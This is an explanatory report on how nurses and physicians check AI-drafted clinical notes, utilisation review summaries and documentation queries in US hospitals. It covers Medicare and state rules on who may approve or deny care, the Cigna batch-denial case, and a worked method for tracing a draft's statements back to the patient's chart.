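# Human Checking of AI Drafts in Hospital Utilisation Review and Clinical Documentation

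## Utilisation review, clinical documentation integrity and the AI drafts they use

Utilisation review (UR) checks whether a patient's admission, level of care and length of stay are medically necessary, and so whether an insurer will pay for them. Clinical documentation integrity (CDI) is the hospital work of ensuring that the medical record describes a patient's conditions accurately and fully enough to support coding and billing. In American hospitals, registered nurses do most of both jobs and pass disputed cases to physicians. Much of the work is reading what clinicians wrote about a patient and using it to write something else, such as a summary for the insurer or a question to the doctor.

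Software now writes first drafts of many of these documents and of the clinical notes they are based on. An AI draft is any text that a machine writes for the record or the insurer. Hospitals rely on the nurse or physician who receives the draft to find its mistakes.

### How hospitals get paid for a stay

Much of the vocabulary comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals at rates it fixes in advance, with separate payment systems for inpatients and outpatients. The programme and its patients spent $185 billion on hospital services in 2024, according to *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Private insurers, including those that run the Medicare Advantage plans many older Americans choose instead, also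 review hospital care before they pay for it.

A doctor's order determines which of the two systems applies. Medicare's guide, *Inpatient or outpatient hospital status affects your costs*, explains that a patient becomes an inpatient when formally admitted under such an order. Without one, the patient is an outpatient, even after a night in a hospital bed. Such a night is usually for observation, in which staff treat and monitor the patient while the doctor decides whether to admit them. Medicare Interactive's *Outpatient Hospital Services* warns that observation may look no different from an inpatient stay to the patient. But an inpatient owes a single deductible, $1,736 in 2026, while an observation patient owes a copayment for each service, and these can add up to more than the deductible. Status can also affect whether Medicare covers a nursing facility afterwards.

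According to CSSC Operations' *Observation Care*, a doctor will generally keep a patient under observation rather than admit them if they are unlikely to need at least two midnights of medically necessary hospital care. *The Two-Midnight Rule*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes the problems that preceded the rule. CMS auditors had found high error rates in inpatient bills for care that belonged in an outpatient setting, and more patients were spending long periods under observation. Since February 2025, patients whom a hospital admits and then moves to observation during the same visit have been able to file a fast appeal, as described in *Appeal when a hospital changes your status*.

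The payment for an inpatient stay depends heavily on the patient's diagnoses. MedPAC's *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2025) explains that Medicare assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group, mainly according to the patient's conditions and treatment, and adjusts the hospital's base rate to match the group's expected cost. The 2008 edition of the same guide counted 335 basic groups, most of them split into two or three versions according to whether the patient also had a complication or comorbidity, or a major one. Medicare still splits groups this way, so one extra diagnosis in the record can move a stay into a better-paid group.

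An insurer that disagrees with the hospital can issue a denial, which is a refusal to pay all or part of the bill. Some denials concern medical necessity, the standard a payer applies in deciding whether the patient needed care at the level the hospital gave. In *Understanding Medical Necessity Improves Utilization Review Process, Reduces Denials*, India Watson, a nurse and manager at MCG Health, reduces the standard to whether the patient needs to be in the hospital and whether the same services could be provided in an outpatient setting. Other denials accept the admission but dispute a diagnosis, most often sepsis or respiratory failure. ACDIS's *2025 CDI Week Industry Overview Survey* (2025) polled 783 people in the field, for whom ACDIS is the professional association. Of those answering, 85% listed sepsis among their five most-denied diagnoses and 78% listed respiratory failure.

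Some denials are wrong. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82% of appeals against refused prior authorisations succeeded at least in part. Few people appeal, and those who do presumably have the better cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the average denial. It does show that the paperwork matters, because the same patient can get a different answer when somebody makes the case again.

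### What the two jobs produce

Insurers and hospitals both carry out UR for the same stay. It can happen before treatment (prior authorisation), during the stay (concurrent review) or after it (retrospective review). In the hospital, a nurse compares the chart with admission criteria and sends the insurer a summary of the clinical facts that justify the stay. If the case does not meet the criteria, the nurse refers it to a committee that includes a physician. *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services — Conditions of Participation for Utilization Review* notes that in most hospitals the referral goes to the physician advisor, a doctor whom the hospital employs or contracts to decide referred cases and argue them with insurers.

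CDI staff read the same chart for a different purpose. They look for diagnoses that are missing, vague, contradictory or unsupported by the findings, according to ACDIS's *How to Review a Medical Record* (2018). Their main product is the query, a written question asking the treating physician to clarify or add to the record. If the laboratory reports a haemoglobin of 10 g/dL and the doctor orders treatment, but no note names a condition, the CDI specialist may not add "anaemia" herself. She cites the result and where it appears in the chart, and asks the doctor what it means.

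About 74% of respondents to the 2025 ACDIS survey held a nursing licence, and 71% had access to a physician advisor. The most common workload was six to ten new inpatient reviews a day, plus follow-up reviews of charts already open. About 42% worked in departments that report to the revenue side of the hospital. ACDIS surveys its own community, so smaller hospitals without a CDI programme are barely represented.

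### From the conversation to the claim

Each document in a hospital stay draws on an earlier one.

| Document | Written from | Who answers for it | AI that may draft it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Conversation with the patient, or dictation | Treating clinician | Speech recognition, ambient scribe |
| UR summary | Notes, orders and results in the record | UR nurse | Record summariser |
| Query | The same record | CDI specialist | Query generator |
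| Coded claim | Notes and answered queries | Coder | Code-suggestion software |

An invented case shows why the order matters. A woman with pneumonia tells her doctor that she does not use oxygen at home, but the draft note records that she does, and the doctor signs it. The UR summary repeats the error, which makes her look sicker than she is. The doctor then receives a query, based on the home oxygen, about whether the patient has chronic respiratory failure, a diagnosis that can raise the payment. If the doctor agrees, the coder puts it on the claim. The doctor could still stop the error at the query, but only by remembering the conversation or distrusting her own signed note. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) describes the same spread in general terms, with clinicians copying old text into new notes and billing staff and later clinicians relying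 on it.

The tools in the last column work differently and can go wrong in different places. Speech recognition, the oldest, uses a neural network trained on large collections of recorded speech to convert sound into likely words, and a model of the language to help choose between words that sound alike. A clinician who dictates gets back something close to a transcript. Elsayed finds that background noise, distance from the microphone and unfamiliar accents all make the transcript worse.

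An ambient scribe adds a second stage. The software records the consultation, transcribes it and separates the speakers. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, then rewrites the transcript as a structured note. The model rightly leaves out most of the conversation, including small talk, but it may also drop a remark that mattered or add one that nobody made, so the note can be wrong even where the transcript was right.

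Record summarisers take text from the chart (notes, results and orders) and give it to a language model with an instruction, for example to set out the reasons for an inpatient admission. Mello and colleagues report that such tools also fill in insurance forms and draft appeal letters. The chart may run to hundreds of pages, and what the model includes affects the case as much as its wording does.

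Query generators search the record for findings, such as a laboratory value or a drug, that suggest a diagnosis the notes leave out or leave vague. They then fill in a template or have a language model word the question. Some prompt the doctor while she is still writing. The April 2026 draft of ACDIS and AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026) treats any message as a query if it offers a provider a specific diagnosis to consider for a specific patient, whatever the vendor calls it (AHIMA is the association for health records professionals). The final edition has since replaced all earlier ones. In *Note from the ACDIS Director*, which announces the final edition, Hendren (2026) quotes working group member Rana Abuzir as saying that the standard should be the same whether a person or a machine produces the query.

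### How many hospitals use them

The best national figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to a 2025 American Hospital Association survey and weighted them to represent the country. About 77% of hospitals used generative AI. Ambient documentation was the most common use, at 73%. Other uses included generating or suggesting billing codes from the chart (45%), summarising charts for nursing handoffs (33%), generating prior authorisations (30%) and summarising charts when patients moved to other care (26%).

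Growth was fast, though slightly slower than the headline suggests. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024, but they counted only tools built into the electronic record. On the same measure, the 2025 figure was 61%, nearly double.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used a different method and also found wide adoption. It classed 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using records software from Epic, the largest supplier, as adopters by June 2025. It counted a hospital as soon as its parent system started to install a tool, so some of those hospitals may have had few users or none. A hospital can also truthfully report using ambient documentation while most of its doctors still type their notes, and individual doctors do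 report much less use. In the American Medical Association's survey *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), 28% of physicians said they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

There are no figures for how many hospitals use AI to draft concurrent UR summaries or CDI queries, the central documents in UR and CDI. Richwine and colleagues list neither as a separate use, and prior authorisation is related to UR summaries but not the same. In the 2025 ACDIS survey, 77% of respondents had electronic querying, but that term also covers software that only delivers questions written by people. Gale, in *How AdventHealth Is Using AI to Connect Clinical and Rev Cycle Teams*, describes one health system that uses AI to rank its CDI worklists and streamline physician queries.

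Insurers also use AI. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 56% used AI somewhere in utilisation management and 37% used it for prior authorisation. An insurer's software may well process a hospital's AI-drafted summary before a person at the insurer sees it.

### Checks, and reviews that are not checks

Checking a draft means comparing it with its source. To check a UR summary, a nurse has to open the chart and see whether the oxygen level, the date and the drug are there, even if the summary is clear and plausible. This check can't catch errors in the chart itself. In the pneumonia case, she would find the home oxygen in the signed note and correctly pass the summary, because the mistake was already in the note. To catch it, somebody would have to compare the note with the recording or with a reliable memory of the conversation.

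In a one-tier check, one person compares the draft with its source before anyone uses it. In a two-tier check, a second person of any rank also makes that comparison. Two nurses can form a two-tier check, but a nurse and a senior physician might not form one if the physician never opens the chart.

Hospitals and insurers use the term "second-level review" for several different things, so a hospital that has it does not necessarily have the second check. The vendor brochure *Physician Advisor Service*, from Optum, uses the term for a physician advisor's review of a UR case. Kaiser Permanente's *Prior authorization reviews* uses it for the insurer's next stage of review after a first reviewer recommends denial. In CDI and coding, it means another look at selected kinds of case after discharge and before billing, as in Journal of AHIMA's *Seven Essential Steps for Successful Second Level Review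 Programs*. These reviews often cover deaths, and 43% of respondents to the 2025 ACDIS survey said second-level reviewers look at all of them.

These reviewers answer a different question from the checker's. A physician advisor decides whether the facts in a summary justify an inpatient stay, and can judge that soundly even when those facts are wrong. Mello and colleagues raise the related concern that an AI-generated summary may suggest the "right" answer to an insurer's medical reviewer before the reviewer has looked at anything else. They want insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without such a summary.

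Referral also affects which errors the physician advisor sees. If a draft makes a patient look sicker than she is, the nurse may find that she meets the criteria, and the case never reaches the advisor. A draft that leaves out a serious finding is more likely to be referred, because the patient then seems not to qualify. A hospital can therefore refer many cases for second-level review and still send out many summaries that only one person, or nobody, has compared with the chart. It needs to know which errors get past one person who does make the comparison, and whether a second person catches them.

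## Which decisions belong to nurses and which to physicians

A nurse reviews every hospital UR case first, and whether a physician also reviews it depends mostly on what the nurse finds. The rules for this step differ greatly depending on whether the nurse finds for or against the stay.

### From the nurse's screen to the insurer's doctor

The nurse works from screening criteria, which are checklists of the findings and treatments that support a given level of care for each condition. Most American hospitals buy one of two commercial sets, InterQual or MCG. Criteria for pneumonia might include the patient's oxygen level, breathing rate, blood pressure and need for intravenous drugs. If the nurse finds enough qualifying findings and treatments in the chart, the case meets the criteria. She records that, sends the insurer a summary and sets a date to review the case again.

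If a case doesn't meet the checklist criteria, the nurse refers it to the physician advisor, because a checklist can't anticipate every patient. Someone with mild pneumonia and a recent kidney transplant, for example, may meet none of the criteria and still need a hospital bed. The physician advisor reads the case and usually speaks to the treating physician, who may know something that isn't in the notes. The advisor then either supports the admission or concludes that the patient belongs in observation.

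The insurer follows similar steps. A nurse or software compares the hospital's summary with the insurer's criteria and either approves the stay or passes it to one of the insurer's doctors, who may deny it. The hospital can then ask for a peer-to-peer call, in which the treating physician or the physician advisor argues the case with the insurer's physician. State law sometimes makes this call easier to arrange. The statute amended by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires a written denial to a physician to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it.

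The two doctors will catch a factual error only if one has the chart open and the other quotes something that isn't in it.

### The federal rule for hospitals

Hospitals must meet federal conditions to be paid by Medicare and by Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. One of these conditions, 42 CFR 482.30, covers UR. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) version requires a UR committee of two or more practitioners, at least two of them doctors of medicine or osteopathy. Nobody who took part in the patient's care or has a direct financial interest in the hospital, such as a share in its ownership, may review the case. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, has the same wording on these points.

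The committee must consult the treating practitioner before it finds that an admission or a continued stay is not medically necessary. One member can make this finding if the practitioner agrees, or offers no view when given the chance. Otherwise, at least two members must make it. The committee has two days after the finding to send written notice to the hospital, the patient and the practitioner.

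The rule sets no matching procedure for finding that a stay *is* necessary. It also lets hospitals review a sample of admissions. Hospitals on Medicare's fixed inpatient rates need to review the length of a stay only when they have reason to think it is an extreme case. A hospital whose nurses screen every admission does more than the rule requires.

CMS's later guidance makes the nurse's role clearer. *Clarification of Medicare Payment Policy* (2006) says that a case manager or other UR employee who finds that the criteria were not met cannot change a patient from inpatient to outpatient, unless that employee is a doctor or another practitioner whom the state allows to admit patients. But CMS also wrote that it expected hospitals to employ case managers and other UR staff to help apply the criteria and assist the committee.

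The same guidance covers condition code 44, a billing code for an inpatient admission that the hospital has turned into an outpatient visit. The hospital can use the code only if it makes the change before the patient leaves and before it submits a claim, and only if the treating practitioner agrees. The practitioner's silence doesn't count as agreement, although under the general rule it is enough for a single committee member to find a stay unnecessary.

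A hospital that decides after discharge that it should not have admitted a patient can "self-deny" the stay and bill for less. According to *Condition 44*, an article on the trade news site RACmonitor, any UR employee can screen the case and confirm that it meets the requirements for an inpatient bill, but only a physician member of the UR committee can decide that it does not. Outside companies and doctors who are not on the hospital's staff can help with the screening, but their opinions have no formal weight. A hospital that buys its physician advisor service from a vendor therefore still needs one of its own doctors to rule against a stay.

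Medicaid's separate rule for hospitals is more explicit about approvals. In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Utilization Control*, the UR committee may let a "designee", who need not be a physician, review a continued stay. If the designee finds that the patient still needs the hospital, the committee sets the next review date without further review. If the case does not meet the criteria, it goes to the committee or to a subgroup with at least one physician. If the committee or subgroup finds that the stay is not needed, it must give the attending physician a chance to respond. If that physician supplies new information, at least two physicians must review the case.

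The Medicaid rule has almost identical steps for reviewing the admission itself, but they have no force. The American Medical Association sued, and in 1975 a federal court barred the government from applying them. A footnote in the current text still describes the revision of these steps as under way.

These protections apply to patients in public programmes. RACmonitor's *Deconstructing the Concept of Condition Code 44* explains that no committee physician has to review a change of status for patients with commercial insurance or those in a Medicare Advantage plan that has a contract with the hospital. The hospital follows its own UR process, and a new outpatient order completes the change. A hospital may well send these cases to its physician advisor anyway, but this federal rule does not require it to.

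### Approvals that no physician reviews

Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation is 94%, close to normal, but an AI-drafted summary gives it as 84%, which is dangerously low. A nurse who applies the criteria to the draft approves the case, and no physician advisor sees it.

If the two numbers are reversed, the nurse refers the woman's case to the physician advisor. The advisor calls the treating physician, who remembers that she was struggling to breathe, and one of them checks the chart.

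The example assumes that the nurse screens from the draft. If she applies the criteria to the chart itself, she bases her decision on the right number. But the wrong number can still go to the insurer in the summary, where it would again support approval.

The rules reasonably require more procedure for a finding against a stay than for an approval, because such a finding can leave the patient without coverage and the hospital without most of its payment. An unjustified approval mainly costs the payer, which has its own reviewers and auditors. The same logic applies to the fast appeal, which CMS limits to certain people in traditional Medicare whose status the UR committee changed from inpatient to outpatient observation. A patient whom the hospital wrongly keeps as an inpatient has no equivalent appeal.

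That reasoning was sounder when nurses wrote their summaries from the chart, because one nurse's approval then meant that at least one person had read it. With an AI draft, a nurse may give approval without anyone having read the chart, but the rules on who must decide are the same.

Some other safeguards apply to approvals, though they are loose. A physician must certify that each Medicaid patient needs inpatient care, but that physician has probably never seen the UR summary. Medicaid hospitals must also run medical care evaluation studies, with one in progress at all times and at least one finished each year. The studies must analyse admissions, and the committee must act on any problems they reveal in the review process. A hospital could use one of these studies to compare summaries with charts for a sample of approved cases, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

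The committee's ordinary meetings are unlikely to fill the gap. ICD10monitor's *Strategies for Creating a Valuable Utilization Review Committee* has UR specialists and physician advisors handle the daily cases while the committee discusses aggregated data. A misquoted oxygen level will not show up in a table of denial rates, and if anything it lowers them.

### Who may deny care at the insurer

Insurers work under similar rules. For Medicare Advantage plans, the main provision is 42 CFR 422.566(d), reproduced by FindLaw. It applies only when a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity. "A physician or other appropriate health care professional" must then review the request before the plan refuses it. The reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor, but must have a current, unrestricted licence and enough expertise for the case, including knowledge of Medicare's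 coverage criteria.

A broader provision in the Code of Federal Regulations requires each plan to employ a physician as medical director, who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all its medical-necessity decisions, including approvals. The director can be accountable for every decision while reading only a few, so the duty is to run a sound process rather than to check each case.

Few federal rules govern the use of AI in these decisions. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Medicare Advantage plans may use AI to help decide prior authorisations if the tool takes account of the patient's own clinical condition. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, traces this to 2023 regulations and 2024 guidance. It adds that the Trump administration did not finalise a later proposal on bias in plans' AI.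 In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny services, but the regulations do not mention AI. The government is also testing AI for some prior authorisations in traditional Medicare, through contractors in six states.

States have gone further, and California's law is the most detailed. Under SB 1120, any staff member at a health plan may approve a request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify one on grounds of medical necessity. AI "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. The human reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Approvals probably don't require a clinician, although one sentence in the law, read alone, seems to reserve every determination of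 medical necessity for one. That sentence refers back to the subdivision on denials, and the subdivision before that one lets plan staff approve requests.

Four other states passed laws against AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer refuses it, and Nebraska's bars insurers from refusing a request based solely on AI output. Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026) from RISE, which organises conferences for health plans. Six of those laws deal with medical necessity or prior authorisation. The table draws on RISE and on The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

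| State law | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny, after reviewing the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Iowa, HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review; a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes any denial or downgrade |
| Alabama, SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Insurers base decisions on the patient's own history and circumstances and disclose their use of AI |
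| Colorado, HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews each medical-necessity denial before it goes out |
| Georgia, SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review before any denial, and AI may not override the peer |
| Utah, SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

The seventh, in Illinois, starts in 2028 and requires a person to review each insurer decision to downcode a claim, which means paying it at a lower rate than the hospital or doctor billed. A similar Indiana law took effect in July 2026.

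The wording of these laws matters more than the number of states that have them. A ban on AI as the sole basis for a denial is easy to satisfy, at least on paper, because the insurer needs only a clinician who agrees with the software. California and Washington list what the reviewer has to consider, which gives a regulator specific points to ask about. None of these laws, as the sources describe them, requires a clinician to compare an approved request with the patient's chart. Georgia's may come closest to covering approvals. RISE describes it as a ban on any coverage decision based solely on AI, while The National Law Review describes the human review requirement as applying to adverse decisions.

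Many patients fall outside these laws. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. They also govern plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, because the federal benefits law ERISA generally exempts such plans from state insurance law. KFF notes that most workers with coverage through a job are in these plans. ERISA entitles them to a "full and fair" review, but no federal guidance yet explains what that means when software does some of the reviewing. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override many state AI laws.

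Legislators have focused less on hospitals than on insurers, but a California law that takes effect in January 2027 does cover hospitals. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The law exempts automated documentation that involves no professional judgment. A UR summary that only collects facts from the chart might qualify for that exemption, but a tool that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor would be less likely to.

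### A signature without a reading

Many of these laws rely on clinicians to sign denials. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had clinicians doing this well before language models became a concern.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PXDX. The software checked claims against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses, and flagged those that did not match. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds.

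Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her around 40 hours at the average pace. Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and the denials carried a doctor's name.

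Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, that reviews took place after patients had received care, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law.

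One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, was a doctor and appealed. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, which had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is only one case, and Cigna itself estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so there are few others to learn from.

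Litigation followed and has moved slowly. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members had sued in a California federal court, accusing the company of failing to give claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". More than three years after the original report, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs had asked the court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. KFF describes a settlement in a separate case between the Department of Labor and a large administrator of employer plans. The department had alleged that the company denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each case, and the settlement set up a fund to compensate patients.

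Cigna's system dealt with cheap tests that patients had already had, so we can't infer from its speeds how an insurer's doctor handles a hospital stay worth many thousands of dollars. The case does show that someone can provide a required signature without reading anything. The signature identifies who is responsible for the decision, but not whether that person compared anything with the patient's record. Somebody would have to check that separately, for instance in the log of who opened the file and for how long.

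When a hospital nurse clicks "accept" on a drafted summary, her click is no better evidence that she compared it with the patient's record than the Cigna doctor's signature was of a similar check. The incentives differ, since Cigna saved money on each denial and the nurse gains nothing from an error.

Even reviewers who open the file may not be free to disagree with the AI. Mello and colleagues use the phrase "toothless human-in-the-loop" for reviews that satisfy the law without being thorough. They report a worry that insurers press their reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs. They also note that claims staff often lack clinical training and are under extreme time pressure, which makes AI errors harder to spot.

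### Which cases software sends to people

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have taken the same position, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. By the insurers' account, software approves the easy requests and a clinician decides the rest, which is roughly what the state laws require.

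Stacie Sutter is a vice president at Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she speaks for the other side of the dispute. She accepts that the claim is technically true but argues that it omits something important: the software determines which requests a clinician sees and in what condition they arrive. It approves the requests it classes as low risk and sends on the others for scrutiny. Reviewers who might once have looked at a random sample of automatic approvals now spend their time on cases the software has already singled out. A doctor in that position never sees a normal request, and may reasonably assume that something is wrong with every request on the screen.

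Survey figures quoted in the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* fit parts of both accounts. About three in four plans in the individual and group markets said they used AI to approve prior authorisations, while 8–12% said they used it to support denials. The advocacy group calls the second use "automated denials", but the figures don't establish that, since a person may still issue a denial that AI supports. They do count against any suggestion that AI plays no part in denials across the industry.

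Selecting cases for review is not wrong in itself, and it predates AI. Hospital nurses do it every day using screening criteria, and PXDX did it with a list. If the flagged requests are the weaker ones, a physician's time is better spent on them than on a random selection. Sutter's objection holds only if the software flags the wrong cases, or if a flagged request is more likely to be denied than a similar unflagged one.

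Insurers could settle this with their own data. Sutter wants them to publish approval, denial and overturn rates by type of service, separately for requests their software sends to clinicians and those it doesn't. Little of this data is public. Mello and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI. Washington's new law requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorisation denials that AI aided. That figure will show how common AI-aided denials are, but it can't show whether the routing is fair without the matching figure for approvals. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), published on 30 November, still lists as open questions who reviews AI's work and how anyone can override it.

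Hospitals and insurers argue about wrongful denials because those are the errors people complain about. The choice of which cases go to a physician also affects wrongful approvals. The hospital nurse passes the case with the misquoted oxygen level of 84% because that figure meets the criteria, and the insurer's software may approve it for the same reason. If it does, no physician on either side sees the case. How many errors are missed this way depends on the share of cases each side refers to physicians and on whether anyone samples the rest.

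Ensemble and a national insurer have automated prior authorisation for radiology so that nobody on either side, not even a nurse, handles the request. Software fills in the fields the insurer needs, and an answer comes back within an hour. Sutter puts the success rate at 92%, but she did not say how many of the successful requests matched the patient's record.

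## Checking an AI-drafted summary for the insurer

A nurse who checks an AI-drafted UR summary traces each fact to its source in the chart, confirms the details, looks for important facts the draft leaves out, and then applies the admission criteria. The criteria come last because a nurse who starts with them will look mainly at the facts that decide the case, and may stop once she has enough of them.

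### From the draft back to the chart

Suppose software has drafted a summary about a 71-year-old man who came in with pneumonia on 3 March. A nurse reviews the draft on the morning of 5 March. Most of it is right, but it contains four errors.

| AI draft | Chart | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate of 32 a minute on arrival | Observations: 23 a minute on arrival | Wrong value |
| Receiving intravenous antibiotics | Drug record: changed to tablets on 4 March | Out of date |
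| Confused on arrival | Emergency note: "not confused" | Lost negation |
| Nothing about the kidneys | Laboratory: creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, doubled between 3 and 4 March | Omission |

The nurse should trace each statement to the place where the fact was first recorded, starting from the software's link to the chart if there is one and searching the chart herself if there isn't. For a breathing rate, that place is the observations chart, where a nurse or a monitor entered it, rather than a doctor's note that quotes it. For a drug, it is the record of doses given, since a doctor can order a drug that the patient never receives. A working link is weak evidence that a statement is correct, because the software may link the statement to a real passage that doesn't support it.

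With the passage open, she reads the details one at a time. She checks each number's units and circumstances as well as its digits, because an oxygen level measured while the patient is breathing extra oxygen means something different from the same level on ordinary air. Dates matter because the nurse reviews the same stay more than once, and a sentence that was true at Monday's review can be false by Wednesday's. The line about antibiotics was correct on 3 March, but software that draws on the admission note could keep repeating it for the rest of the stay. Negations are short and easy to lose, and if the draft drops the "not" from "not confused", it describes a much sicker man.

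The kidney result is harder to find because nothing in the draft points to it. The nurse has to read the chart as if the draft did not exist: the newest note from each doctor involved, the results since the last review, the drug record and the observations. She looks for findings that weaken the hospital's case as well as those that help it. The hospital has more reason to report the creatinine than the tablets, but an insurer that pays on an incomplete summary may later read the full chart and ask for its money back.

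The corrected summary describes a man who breathes 23 times a minute, thinks clearly and takes tablets. He may no longer meet the pneumonia criteria for a hospital stay, though his kidney problems may justify it on their own. The draft might have won approval even though three of its statements were false by the time of the review and it left out the best reason for keeping him. If the nurse finds that he doesn't meet the criteria, she refers him to the physician advisor as usual, and the advisor starts from an accurate summary.

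Most of the work in preparing a summary for the insurer is reading the patient's record. Drafting software spares the nurse the writing, but she still has to read the record to check the draft fully.

### When the note itself is wrong

A doctor examines a woman with a cough and says that her oxygen saturation is 98%, which is normal. The ambient scribe writes 88% in the draft note, a level at which a hospital would usually consider giving oxygen. The doctor signs the note without noticing the error. The UR software then copies the 88% into its summary for the insurer.

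The UR nurse opens the doctor's note, finds 88% and confirms the figure. With that figure, the case would probably meet the criteria and go no further, but suppose the hospital also sends a sample of approved cases to its physician advisor. The advisor opens the same note and finds the same number. This is a two-tier check, but neither reviewer catches the error because both compare the summary with the note and neither has the recording.

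The note contains the same mistake as the summary, so checking the summary against the note makes the mistake look verified. If the note had said 98% and the software had misquoted it, either reader would have seen the mistake when they opened it.

Other parts of the chart could still reveal the error. Hospital staff usually measure oxygen saturation many times, so a single 88% in a doctor's note is suspicious if the recorded observations never fall below 96%. The lack of any order for oxygen is also suspicious. A nurse who looks for the original measurement, and not just a sentence containing the number, has a decent chance of catching the error, although she might reasonably assume the 88% was a brief dip that nobody charted.

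Many facts in a UR summary have no second record, such as how long the patient had been short of breath or whether she took her tablets at home. The doctor has the best chance of correcting a mistake in these facts when signing, as with the home oxygen in the earlier pneumonia case.

If a hospital scored the nurse and the advisor against the note, it would give both full marks, even though both missed an error that it would find by scoring them against what the doctor said.

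### What vendors and hospitals have measured

The accuracy of a UR summary depends on how many of its statements match the chart and how many of the chart's important findings it includes. Vendors and their customers tend to promote other figures, which are easier to collect.

Some of them concern software that predicts a patient's status but doesn't draft text. The Care Level Score, from the software company Xsolis, estimates early in a stay whether the patient belongs in inpatient care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Peer-Reviewed Evidence that AI is Reshaping Concurrent Authorization*, a sponsored article promoting research on Xsolis products, describes a study of the score at Baylor Scott & White Health, a Texas hospital group. The study found that when the score indicated inpatient care, the patient left the hospital as an inpatient 86% of the time.

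Of every 100 patients the score marked as inpatients, 86 ended up as inpatients. The figure does not cover the patients the score marked for observation. It is also hard to judge without knowing how common inpatient status was in the sample. If 80% of patients left as inpatients, a program that answered "inpatient" every time would be right 80% of the time. And a patient's status at discharge reflects what the hospital decided, which may not be what the patient needed or what the insurer agreed to pay for. A nurse could sensibly use such a score to choose which charts to read first, but not to check whether a sentence in a summary is true.

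At Yale New Haven Health, the share of patients who left under observation status fell from 16.69% to 12.75% after the health system brought AI into its UR work. The sponsored article interprets this fall as a sign that staff were identifying inpatients more precisely. That may be true, since nurses reported that the software helped them find relevant conditions in the chart. But the rate would also fall if the hospital simply admitted more borderline patients, and hospitals are generally paid more for inpatient stays. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the extra inpatient stays insurers or auditors later rejected.

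The article's third study, from Mayo Clinic, tested predictions of each patient's diagnosis-related group and expected length of stay. It reports that the correct group was among the top three predictions 81% of the time. Clinicians there found the length-of-stay estimate most useful because it helped them plan beds and discharges, a benefit unrelated to checking a summary.

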